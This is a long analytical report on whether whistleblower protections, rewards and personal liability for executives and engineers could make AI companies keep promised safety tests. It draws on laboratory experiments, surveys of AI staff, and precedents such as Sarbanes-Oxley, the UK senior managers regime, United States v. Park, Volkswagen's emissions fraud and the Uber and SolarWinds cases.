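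Being able to blame someone else also affects people's willingness to report problems, though perhaps not everywhere. In a 2007 experiment in the United States and South Korea, Keil, Im and Mähring gave some participants a chance to shift the blame for the project's problems onto someone else. This affected the Americans' willingness to report, but had no statistically significant effect on the Koreans'. The programmer who deleted the check can easily blame only the manager, who may be the person receiving the report.

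These experiments support naming a responsible person in advance, because that makes clear whose job it is to report. But it might also make everyone else feel less responsible. If the company names the head of safety, a programmer has a better excuse for saying nothing. A company could avoid this by giving every employee a duty to report a skipped test while leaving the release decision to one or two executives.

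### What people predict and what they do

All of these participants were describing what they would do. In an experiment at a university in Amsterdam, Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange measured how far such answers can be trusted (*To Defy or Not to Defy*, 2012).

An experimenter told each student about a planned study of sensory deprivation and said that participants in an earlier trial had panicked and hallucinated. He asked the student to write a message persuading friends to take part, without mentioning the dangers. The room contained forms and a mailbox for reporting the study to a research ethics committee, and the experimenter left the student alone for several minutes. The students could do as he asked, refuse, or report him. The researchers described the same situation to a separate group and asked what they would do and what a typical student would do.

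| | Obey | Refuse | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction for themselves (138 students) | 3.6% | 31.9% | 64.5% |
| Prediction for a typical student (same group) | 18.8% | 43.9% | 37.3% |
| Actual behaviour (149 students) | 76.5% | 14.1% | 9.4% |

The students who made predictions rated themselves about seven times as likely to report as the students who actually faced the choice proved to be. Their predictions for a typical student were lower, but still far too high. Reporting was also relatively easy in this experiment, because the harm was plain, the form was within reach, and no one's career depended on the experimenter.

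The earlier calculation gave each of the ten people who knew about the skipped test a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them speaks up rises from 40% to about 63% if each reports at the same rate as the students. Both figures assume that the ten decide independently, but a climate of silence could affect all of them at once.

The programmers' predictions may also differ from how they would behave. People usually want to look honest, even in an anonymous questionnaire, so the share of professionals who would write the cheating software may well be higher than the 40% who admitted it.

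### Rewards, protection and the crowding-out dispute

Economists have tried to make the choice more realistic by paying participants according to what they do, as Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo did in *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020). In their laboratory experiment, some participants could profit from a fraud that cost others money, and participants playing employees decided whether to report it. The researchers varied whether reporting earned a reward and whether members of the public could express approval or disapproval of the employee.

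Rewards significantly increased reporting. The prospect of social judgement encouraged employees to report when the public could easily see the harm, but discouraged them when the harm was hard to see. The harm from a skipped safety test is hard to see. Until something goes wrong, the public sees no victims, and may see only an employee attacking a popular product.

Some worry that paying people to do the right thing may weaken their moral reasons for doing it, an effect psychologists and economists call crowding out. In their experiment, Butler and colleagues found no substantial crowding out of the motives they studied. An earlier study by Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel gave more reason for concern. *The Incentives Matrix* (2010) presented more than 2,000 American employees with a hypothetical case of misconduct and different legal incentives to report it. Rewards made people more willing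 to report misconduct that did not greatly trouble them. When people found the misconduct morally offensive, a reward was often unnecessary and could reduce their willingness to report.

Different methods may explain part of the disagreement. Feldman and Lobel asked people what they would do, and people may not like to admit that money would sway them. Butler and colleagues observed real choices, so their result deserves more weight. But taking a few dollars from strangers in a laboratory is a minor wrong, so their participants may not have had strong moral motives for a reward to displace. Neither experiment closely resembles the case that matters here, an employee who believes that a company is endangering thousands of people and would also be paid for reporting it.

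Studies of real whistleblowers suggest that moral and financial motives can coexist. Beri and Baker studied 30 well-known cases and judged that at least 87% of the whistleblowers had moral reasons and that money played a part in 27%, although rewards were rarely available. They also cite a study of people who had sued pharmaceutical companies under a law that gives successful whistleblowers a share of the proceeds. These people named integrity, justice and altruism as their main reasons. Whistleblowers have an interest in giving such reasons, and Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case. But their sample includes nobody who stayed silent, so it can't show whether a reward would have changed anyone's mind.

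If crowding out happens, a small reward is the worst choice, because it could weaken the moral motive without covering the employee's losses. The programmer with $2 million in shares at risk might find a $300,000 reward insulting.

Protecting whistleblowers can also encourage false reports. Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider ran a laboratory experiment, *Whistleblower Protection* (2020), in which employees could report their employer truthfully or falsely, and prosecutors decided whether to investigate. When employees could easily get protection by claiming to believe that a crime had occurred, they made more reports, both true and false. The false reports made prosecutors less willing to investigate, which weakened deterrence. The problem was smaller when protection depended on evidence.

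The AI laws fall between these rules, since they protect mistaken employees only if their belief is reasonable. The experiment supports keeping that requirement. It also supports LawAI's proposal for a specialist office, because investigators who can quickly recognise a weak report have less reason to ignore the others.

### Surveys of people who work on AI

Hardly anyone in these experiments worked on advanced AI, as far as the published accounts show. The most direct evidence about people who do comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), the nonprofit behind the campaign to publish company policies. Its founder, Karl Koch, described the early results of an anonymous survey in a 2025 podcast episode, The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*:

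- 55% of respondents did not know about their company's whistleblowing policy, although the company claimed to have one.
- More than 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers.
- About half had little confidence in their own ability to judge whether something they saw was a serious risk.
- None was confident that the government would understand a report or act on it.

Most had no training in how to report. Some staff at one company were unsure whether they were allowed to take a concern to the board.

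Unlike the other barriers, the respondents' doubts about their own judgement are specific to this industry. An accountant can recognise a forged invoice as wrongdoing, but AI staff may struggle to tell how serious a risk is. Koch described a senior member of one company's safety staff who rated the difficulty of assessing risks as an extremely high barrier to speaking up. Junior staff often rated it lower, which he thought might reflect their narrower work or the small number of people he had asked. Staff should find it easier to judge a skipped test than to assess a risk.

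Respondents also worried about retaliation that is hard to prove. One, quoted on AIWI's campaign page *AI Companies*, expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Another found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. A former employee told AIWI that managers were automatically notified when someone took the whistleblowing training. Such notifications would give employees a reason to avoid the course that explained their rights.

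AIWI recruited respondents through its own network, using a separate survey link for each company, and through a public call for responses. People recruited this way have probably thought about whistleblowing more than their colleagues have, so the share of all staff who don't know their company's policy could be higher than 55%. They may also distrust their employers or the government more than their colleagues do, so the survey could exaggerate distrust. In *Call on AI Companies*, the post that launched the campaign, AIWI reported that every insider it had spoken to wanted companies to publish their policies. This may mean that the demand is reasonable, or that AIWI mostly hears from people who agree with it.

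Koch did not give the number of respondents alongside these percentages, and their precision depends on it. If 20 people answered the question about policies, 55% is 11 people, and the true share among similar staff could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. With 200 respondents, the range would be roughly 48% to 62%. AIWI also campaigns for better protection, which gives it an interest in finding that protection is poor.

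The survey is also becoming dated, since it came before California's SB 53 required large developers to tell their risk staff about their rights and before the European AI Office opened its reporting tool. AIWI has since prepared a more careful survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and includes industry trivia questions to catch impostors. Respondents can skip any question, including which company they work for. That may persuade nervous people to take part, but it will make companies harder to compare. AIWI says it does not intend to rank them.

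*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a survey by Movchan Agency. Of the AI workers who responded, 82% said they had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. More than half had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing equity.

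These reasons are believable, but the 82% does not show that staff hide most safety problems. The question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so the figure would include someone who didn't challenge an inflated sales claim. It also includes anyone who stayed silent even once. After sixteen concerns, an employee with a 90% chance of raising each one has an 81% chance of having kept quiet at least once. A more useful survey would ask about the most recent serious safety concern, whom the employee told, and what happened next.

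AIWI has documented six people from AI and large technology companies who raised concerns publicly, and another 16 cases in which insiders raised concerns anonymously through journalists. Some of these insiders may have trusted anonymity more than legal protection.

### From small stakes to millions in equity

An experiment can change one thing at a time. Butler and colleagues offered a reward to some participants and not to others, so they could attribute the extra reports to the reward. Outside the laboratory, a government that introduces rewards often strengthens protection for whistleblowers and hires investigators at the same time, and nobody knows how much wrongdoing went unreported before. Experiments are therefore good evidence that rewards can encourage reporting, but poor evidence of how large a reward an AI company's employee would need.

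A participant in a laboratory experiment can lose a small payment, with no consequences after the session. Sayidali and colleagues recount that the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement. An employee can also lose friends, a visa and the chance to work for the few companies that do similar work. A reward that persuades people to accept a $5 cost may not persuade them to risk losses like these, even if it is proportionally larger, because few people would gamble most of what they own on a regulator's decision.

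Participants in laboratory experiments also usually know that someone has broken a rule, where to report it and what will follow. Many of the AI staff who answered AIWI's survey knew none of this. An experiment that gives everyone a way to report can't detect people who would have stayed silent because they didn't know how to report.

These differences suggest that experiments overstate how often AI staff would report, but employees also have more time to decide, which could make them more likely to report. The students in Amsterdam had minutes to decide, alone, about an experimenter they had just met. Employees can take months to gather evidence, consult a lawyer and find colleagues who share their concern. At least two thirds of the whistleblowers whom Beri and Baker studied made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. A report that takes months, however, would come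 too late for a launch ten days away.

AI companies could run better experiments on speaking up than universities could, because the participants would be actual staff who hold equity in the company. A company could train randomly chosen teams in how to report concerns to the board several months before training the rest, then compare how many concerns each group raised and how many led to a change. The training would cost very little.

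## The record of holding executives and engineers personally liable

No court or regulator appears to have punished an executive or programmer at an AI company for breaking a safety duty. AI safety laws mostly penalise companies, so evidence about personal liability has to come from other fields, such as accounting, banking, food and cars. Supporters of personal liability expect it to reach the people who make the decisions and make them follow the rules. Three regimes have run long enough to test both expectations.

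| | Sarbanes-Oxley certification (US) | Senior managers regime (UK) | Responsible corporate officer doctrine (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can be liable | Chief executive and finance chief of a public company | Senior managers whom the financial regulators have approved | Officers with authority over the violation |
| What the authorities must prove | The officer knew that the certified report was false | The firm broke a rule in the manager's area, and the manager did not take reasonable steps | The officer could have prevented or corrected the violation |
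| Heaviest penalty | 20 years in prison | Seven years in prison for a reckless decision that makes a bank fail; otherwise an unlimited fine and a ban | A year in prison for a first offence |
| Main evidence of its effects | Comparisons of companies before and after the law | A regulator's survey, and counts of cases | Counts of prosecutions |

### Signing for the accounts

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* describes the act's two certification rules. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify the company's financial reports and vouch for the internal controls behind them. Section 906 adds criminal penalties for knowing or wilful violations.

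An equivalent for AI would require the chief executive to certify that the company had run every test it promised. In the case of the skipped weapons test, he would have had to vouch for the process that produced the slide reading "safety evaluation complete". But prosecutors would still have to prove that he knew the slide was wrong.

Convicting a chief executive of certifying false financial reports can be difficult even in a huge fraud. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first to stand trial on that charge. Five of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud, but a jury acquitted him in 2005. In a later civil case, which required less proof, a judge ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

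In the summer of 2002, the SEC ordered the heads of 947 large companies to certify their accounts under oath, and Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem studied how investors responded. According to Florida State University (2007), where Haslem taught, they found that certification did not sway investors. "The market had already sorted out which were good or bad," Haslem said. So investors learned little from the signatures, but the study didn't test whether executives became more careful. A signature might be more informative at an AI company, because outsiders have no audited record of its safety tests.

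Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys came closer to measuring conduct in a 2008 article. Managers can inflate profits by adjusting the estimates that go into the accounts or by changing the business itself, for example by cutting research just before the year ends. Use of the first method rose until 2002, then fell as use of the second increased. The timing doesn't prove that certification caused either change, because the scandals might have made managers more cautious even without the Act. But an AI company could plausibly respond in the same way, by running every test it had promised and making the tests easier to pass.

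Pozner, Mohliver and Moore had a better comparison group. Section 404 of the Act, which requires companies to assess their internal controls, exempted some firms that closely resembled those it covered. Among companies that had to correct their published accounts, exempt ones became more likely to replace their chief executives after the Act, while those covered by section 404 became less likely to. Pozner and colleagues interpret this as a certification effect. Replacing the chief executive is a costly way to show that a company is serious about reform, and complying with a strict law may show the same thing.

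A defender of the Act could reply that companies with better controls make more innocent mistakes and fewer fraudulent ones, so fewer of their executives deserve to lose their jobs. The result also concerns section 404, not the signature itself. It is still a warning for AI safety, because a company that could point to a certified safety process might find it easier to keep an executive who had skipped a test.

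Many chief executives protected themselves by making subordinates certify the figures for their own units. This can be defensive paperwork that moves blame down the hierarchy, but it can also help the chief executive find out what is wrong, which is what Congress wanted. In the skipped-test case, a certificate from the research manager would help only if someone checked it against the test results.

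### Named managers in British banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, British politicians complained that almost no senior banker had answered for it. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in 2016, assigns responsibility in advance. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and each firm keeps a map showing how these fit together. IFLR's *PRIMER* explains that when something goes wrong, regulators consult both documents and can act against the responsible manager if that person did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in the post.

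The regime also requires firms to certify each year that certain staff below the executives are fit for their jobs, including people who approve the release of trading algorithms. A firm may not pay a manager's fine, which removes one of the easiest ways to undo a personal penalty.

The most thorough official review came from the Prudential Regulation Authority (2020), which supervises banks and insurers. It combined interviews and regulatory data with a survey of 140 firms. About 95% of them reported a positive effect on individual behaviour, according to DLA Piper's *PRA evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime*, though the regulator also found unintended effects, such as a lack of diversity in recruitment.

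That figure's main weakness is that the firms were telling their own regulator how well they were behaving. The survey also did not compare misconduct before and after 2016. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objected that the 120 firms surveyed were less than a tenth of the 1,500 that the authority regulates. This is a lesser weakness, because 120 randomly chosen firms would give a result accurate to within about four percentage points.

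Case counts don't settle the matter either, because few penalties could mean that managers are behaving well or that they have little to fear. MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* reported that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the other main regulator, had fined one senior manager in that time. Later figures in Mondaq's *Has the FCA made individual responsibility in banking a reality* showed that 20 of 24 closed investigations had ended without formal action.

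A critic quoted by MoneyAge thought the high share of abandoned cases pointed to weak enforcement. The Prudential Regulation Authority defends the regime as mainly a tool for supervision, according to Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report*. Regulators can use the map to find the right person and demand an answer long before a fine is necessary. This is plausible, and a count of fines would not include this benefit.

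The fine on Hunter, a former bank chief, was only the third successful case against a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules, according to JD Supra. The first two are more relevant to AI. In 2018, regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter of complaint, but he kept his job. In 2023, they fined Carlos Abarca, the former technology chief of the bank TSB, £81,620 over a botched move to a new computer system that had locked customers out of their accounts. TSB had already paid £48.65 million, and its chief executive at the time was not fined.

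So the regime has reached people at or near the top, though rarely. In April 2026, after ten years of experience with it, the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) set out changes. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2026) found widespread support for streamlining the regime but described it as "widely regarded" as having made the financial system safer, which is a judgement by people who know the industry well rather than a measurement.

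### Guilt without proof of knowledge

Under American food and drug law, prosecutors can convict an executive without proving what he knew, as they had to in Scrushy's case. John Park was the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found food contaminated by rodents in an Acme warehouse, and Park left the matter to subordinates. When inspectors returned and found that the problem had not been fixed, prosecutors charged Park himself. A jury convicted him, and he was fined $250. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975). Kelley Drye's *Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine* notes that the court read the law as imposing a high duty of vigilance on officers in his position.

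Officers are guilty under the responsible corporate officer doctrine if they had the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct a violation and failed to do so. Prosecutors don't have to show that the officers knew about the violation. According to *The Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine*, a commentary from the Food and Drug Law Institute, the main limit is that the law does not expect officers to do what is "objectively impossible".

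If AI law had a similar rule, the slide would not protect the chief executive in the skipped-test case. He had the power to order the test and it never ran, so he would be liable whatever he had read. The programmer had no authority over the release and would probably not be liable. This kind of rule fits the problem of many hands better than any other regime because liability depends on who had power over the outcome, regardless of whose name is in the log.

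Prosecutors have seldom used the responsible corporate officer doctrine. FDLI says cases were rare in the three decades after *Park*, and Cadwalader's *The Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine in the Wake of DeCoster* (2017) adds that the Justice Department rarely seeks prison. Perhaps prosecutors and judges dislike punishing people without the usual proof of guilt.

In 2016, an appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for Jack and Peter DeCoster, who ran an Iowa egg company behind a large salmonella outbreak. Crain (2016), in *Jail Time for Not Knowing*, protested that the two men were going to prison for something their company had done without their knowledge. But the trial judge had found that they knew, or should have known, about the dirty conditions on their farms, which would make them negligent.

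The other case is Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin. Three of its executives pleaded guilty in 2007 to misdemeanours over the company's marketing of the drug. FDLI notes that prosecutors offered no evidence that the executives personally knew of the violations. The three paid $34.5 million between them, and the government barred them from federal health programmes for years. Purdue pleaded guilty in 2020 to further federal crimes committed between 2007 and 2017. Prosecutors never charged the Sackler family, which owned the company. Punishing three executives did not reform Purdue, though a defender of personal liability could say that the owners had the least to fear from prosecution despite having the most influence over the company.

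One company's case can't show whether the doctrine deters others, and the only other evidence for it is counts of prosecutions. *Corporate Crime and Punishment* explains that better evidence is scarce because the American government doesn't measure rates of corporate crime as it does for most other crime, so researchers have to rely on indirect signs. AI safety has the same gap, since nobody knows how many promised tests companies skip.

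### Volkswagen's engineers and its chief executive

Volkswagen's emissions fraud is the closest large precedent for the skipped test, because programmers helped their company deceive a regulator about a safety check. American courts punished an engineer and a manager within about two years of the fraud's discovery in 2015.

James Liang, an engineer who had worked for Volkswagen for 35 years, helped develop the cheating software. He received 40 months in prison for his part in what the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Engineer Sentenced for His Role in Conspiracy* called a nearly ten-year conspiracy. Oliver Schmidt, who had run the company's American environmental and engineering office, received seven years, according to the department's *Volkswagen Senior Manager Sentenced to 84 Months in Prison*.

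Both men were guilty, though a guilty person can still bear more than their share of the punishment. IndustryWeek reported that Schmidt admitted trying to conceal the cheating and told the court, "I only have myself to blame." The judge called him a key conspirator who saw the cover-up as a chance to advance his career.

Liang had given prosecutors important information, DW reported, and they asked for no more than three years in prison and a $20,000 fine. The judge imposed a longer term and ten times the fine because he wanted to send a message to others, according to *VW engineer jailed for emissions scandal*. The sentence may deter engineers from writing such software, but it also gives an engineer who has already written it less reason to come forward and help investigators.

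No court has decided whether Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive at the time, was guilty. American prosecutors charged him in 2018, but Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States. His German trial for fraud and market manipulation began in September 2024 and stopped within days, after he had an accident. The Week's *German court suspends diesel scandal trial of former Volkswagen CEO Winterkorn* (2025) reported that the court suspended the case in July 2025 because he was unfit to stand trial. He denies any criminal responsibility.

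A German court convicted four other former managers and employees of fraud in May 2025. Two received prison terms and two suspended sentences. They have appealed and regard themselves as scapegoats, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Prozess zum VW-Dieselskandal verzögert*. In another case, prosecutors dropped the charges against eight of the eleven suspects in return for payments. The trial of the remaining three had trouble starting in November 2026, and the court has set aside hearing days until the end of 2028.

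Defenders of personal liability can point out that prosecutors in both countries pursued the chief executive. Germany's extradition rule blocked the American case, and his health halted the German one. They can also cite Rupert Stadler, who ran Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi and confessed in 2023 to letting sales of rigged cars continue. He received a suspended sentence and an order to pay €1.1 million. His case shows that a chief executive's guilt can be proved, although neither chief executive went to prison in this affair and the engineer did.

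Delay weakens deterrence as well. In the earlier calculation, a $10 million personal loss deterred the research manager once the chance of detection passed 20%. If the loss comes ten years later and the manager discounts the future at 5% a year, it is equivalent to losing about $6.1 million today, and the chance of detection has to exceed 33%.

*VW-Dieselskandal* reports that Volkswagen paid more than $20 billion in fines and compensation in the United States alone. If the company has behaved better since, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from prison sentences and how much from these payments.

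### Uber and SolarWinds

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Her death was one of the first for which an AI system was partly to blame. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging the company, and the only person prosecuted was the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

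The Herzberg case looks like a clear example of a moral crumple zone, in which the nearest human takes the blame for a system that others designed. Federal investigators found that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and cut the crew from two people to one. Days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager, warned executives and lawyers by email that the test cars were unsafe.

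Vasquez's conviction is defensible by itself. Her job was to watch the road, and investigators named her failure to do so, because she was looking at her phone, as the probable cause of the crash. But it is hard to defend holding nobody responsible for the decisions that left one bored person as the last safeguard, when the same investigators listed Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor.

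In another Uber case, prosecutors charged a much more senior employee, security chief Joe Sullivan. In 2016, hackers stole data on 57 million Uber customers and drivers. Sullivan learned of the theft ten days after testifying under oath to the Federal Trade Commission about Uber's security. His team paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. In 2022, a jury convicted him of obstructing the commission's investigation and concealing a crime. He was sentenced to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025.

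Sullivan made the decisions he was punished for, so this is a better case for personal liability than the crash. But it is imperfect, because the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, had known about the payment, and the judge asked why prosecutors hadn't charged him too.

The SEC tested a broader kind of liability in October 2023, when it sued the software company SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown. Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in a SolarWinds update that thousands of organisations installed. The SEC accused Brown of misleading investors about security weaknesses that he and his colleagues had discussed internally. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024 but allowed one claim about a statement on the company's website to proceed. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, and neither Brown nor SolarWinds paid a penalty.

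Security chiefs who supported Brown warned that the case would discourage staff from describing problems frankly in writing, because the SEC had used internal messages as evidence. If they were right, a similar case against an AI company's head of safety could make skipped tests harder to discover. But the surviving claim against Brown was that the public statement contradicted what he knew, not that he had been candid with colleagues. A company can avoid such a claim by correcting the statement. There is no good data on how many security chiefs changed what they wrote down in response to the case.

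### Lies are easier to punish than risky decisions

Liang, Schmidt, Sullivan and HealthSouth's finance chiefs were all convicted of deceiving someone or hiding something. In these cases, only the DeCosters went to prison just for accepting too much risk, and the special rule for food and drugs made that possible.

It is easier to hold someone liable for a lie than for a decision to launch early, because a lie has a date and usually an identifiable author, while the decision can be defended as a matter of judgement. This also helps explain why liability often doesn't reach executives. Engineers and middle managers write the code and the false reports, and executives can ask for a result without asking how anyone will get it.

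Cooperation between companies and prosecutors may be one reason so few executives face criminal charges. O'Sullivan (2022) describes how the government uses the threat of prosecuting a company to get its help in fighting crime. A company under that threat has good reason to investigate its own staff and hand over what it finds, but less reason to look closely at the people directing the investigation.

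For AI, the record suggests that requiring an executive's signature would be more useful than imposing a general duty to be careful. SB 53 already forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the company pays the penalty. Suppose the chief executive also had to sign the published summary of each model's tests. Signing it while knowing that the weapons test had never been run would be a dated, personal lie. A chief executive who didn't know would escape liability, unless the law also used something like the *Park* rule or the British duty to take reasonable steps.

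The British duty seems the better fit. Under *Park*, a court could punish an executive for a test that a subordinate had faked, though a claim of impossibility might succeed. Under the reasonable-steps rule, the regulator would have to prove that the executive had done too little to check, so he would want a record of his checks. Some of that paperwork would be useless, but a written request for the raw results, with the reply attached, would have exposed the missing test.

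### Proposals to make AI executives liable

Calls for personal liability grew louder in the autumn of 2026. In a Fortune opinion piece, *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) argues that executives should face personal legal consequences when they knowingly put the public at risk. As in the Scrushy trial, prosecutors would have difficulty proving what an executive knew, and executives could avoid liability by not asking about the risks.

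In *Like drunk drivers, AI CEOs should be criminally liable*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) argues that AI companies are failing to control a product they know to be dangerous, and that existing criminal law can deal with the damage. He does not trust the current Justice Department to bring such cases, but notes that it isn't the only body that enforces the law. The comparison with drunk drivers is useful because they can be convicted without intending any harm. It is weaker on measurement, since police can test a driver's blood but there is no agreed limit for recklessness with a model. A company's own safety framework could partly provide a standard, because an executive who cancels a test that the company has publicly described as necessary would struggle to argue that skipping it was reasonable.

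The toughest proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders announced in September 2026. It would pause advanced AI development and prohibit superintelligent systems. According to his office's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, people who violate or try to get around those rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The summary compares this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

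The bill has not become law, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported when it was announced that its level of support was unclear. The summary refers to "persons", not only executives, so a programmer could apparently face the same maximum penalty as a chief executive. The bill penalizes building forbidden systems or evading the pause, so someone who skipped a promised test on a permitted model might not be liable. In October, Sanders (2026) went further and called for prosecuting chief executives "when their products break the law". As worded, this would not depend on what the executive knew or could have prevented.

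People have also tried to hold AI executives liable through civil lawsuits. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They alleged that Altman had brought forward the model's launch and cut its safety testing short. This is an allegation, not a court finding. To prove something like it, a plaintiff or prosecutor would need emails, test logs or a witness from inside the company.

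## Statistics: how often whistleblowing exposes wrongdoing and what follows

Economists have tried to measure how often insiders come forward and what happens when they do. Most of their figures concern accounting fraud, overcharging the government and tax evasion, because these leave court files and payments that researchers can examine. No comparable figures exist for AI developers, and some of the results apply to them much better than others.

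### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Employees exposed more large American corporate frauds around the turn of the century than auditors, journalists or the SEC did. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004. The researchers kept suits against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, and dropped those that judges had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. Further screening left 216 alleged frauds. Almost all of these cases settled, so no court established what the executives had intended. For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to find out who first exposed the alleged fraud.

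In roughly a third of the cases, the company revealed the problem itself, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. The table shows who exposed the other 152 cases and who might expose a skipped AI safety test.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share | Nearest equivalent for a skipped safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17% | Employees |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% | None, unless investors expect the news to hurt the company |
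| Financial analysts | About 14% | Watchdog groups that read published safety documents |
| Journalists | 13% | Journalists |
| Regulators of the company's own industry | 13% | The European AI Office and new state offices |
| Auditors | 10.5% | The auditors that six companies have promised to hire |
| The SEC | 7% | California's attorney general |
| Shareholders and their lawyers | 6% | Very few, because nobody has yet lost money |

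About half of these exposures came from groups whose equivalents in AI safety are new, weak or missing. Employees would therefore probably account for a larger share of exposed AI breaches, but fewer breaches would be exposed overall.

The 17% is a share of known frauds. It doesn't measure how likely an employee is to report a fraud, because nobody knows how many frauds stayed hidden. It may also understate what employees contributed. Dyck and colleagues credited whoever started the exposure, so for Enron they named the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal instead of Sherron Watkins, the executive usually called the Enron whistleblower. They acknowledge that employees may have secretly tipped off some of those they credited.

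Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a federal law against defrauding the government, a private person can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Many of these suits concern healthcare, where the government pays a large share of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds in the sample but only 14% of the others.

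Dyck and colleagues tested several other explanations for this gap. Frivolous suits were less common in healthcare than elsewhere, which is evidence against the idea that rewards attracted weak claims. In regulated industries as a whole, employees were no more likely to come forward. Industries with fewer layers of management had more employee whistleblowers, but allowing for this didn't shrink the gap. However, the percentages imply only about 17 healthcare frauds, of which employees exposed seven, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

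Three employees received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million in settled reward cases. The others had little to gain by coming forward and risked a lot. Ten of the 27 employees who exposed a fraud hid their names, and 82% of the other 17 said that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the protection Congress introduced in 2002 led more employees to come forward. This is unsurprising, because the Labor Department dismissed many of the early retaliation complaints.

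### What a busy hotline means

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 public American companies. Companies with more reports had fewer government fines and major lawsuits, and the amounts involved were smaller. This is the opposite of what one might expect if many reports were a sign of a lot of wrongdoing.

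The two researchers summarised an earlier version of the study in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). They compared companies one standard deviation apart in their use of the system, which is roughly the difference between an average company and one with heavier use than five in six companies. Over the next three years, the company with heavier use had 6.9% fewer lawsuits pending and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

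Stubben and Welch argue that every large company has problems, and that the number of internal reports mostly reflects whether employees trust the system and managers pay attention to it. A manager who hears about a problem early can deal with it before anyone sues. If the number of internal reports mainly reflected the amount of wrongdoing, companies with more of them should also have more reports to regulators, but Stubben and Welch found no evidence of that.

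Good management, rather than the hotline, could also explain the pattern. According to a passage from the study in Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines a Clear Return on Investment*, companies with weak governance, weak internal controls or signs of manipulated earnings were less likely to use their systems actively. Such companies might attract more lawsuits whatever their employees reported. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* names NAVEX Global as the source of the data. NAVEX sells reporting systems, so it benefits from a favourable result, and a sample of its customers can't show how companies without a hotline fared.

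The study gives an AI company's directors reason to worry if nobody uses their reporting channel. Fast-growing companies used their hotlines less than others, and leading AI developers have grown very fast. The study also weakens one excuse for keeping the number of reports secret, that a high number looks bad.

But many hotline reports concern theft or harassment, which senior managers usually want to stop once they know about it. In the skipped-test example, the chief executive had already rejected the safety advice to keep the launch date, so he would learn little from a report that reached only him. The benefits Stubben and Welch found are most likely to carry over when senior managers don't know about the problem, or when the report goes to directors who don't know about it.

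### Whether companies behave better afterwards

*The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (Wilde, 2017) compared companies that had faced a whistleblower's allegation with similar companies that had not. Financial misreporting and aggressive tax avoidance fell significantly at the accused companies relative to the others, and stayed lower for at least two years after the year of the allegation.

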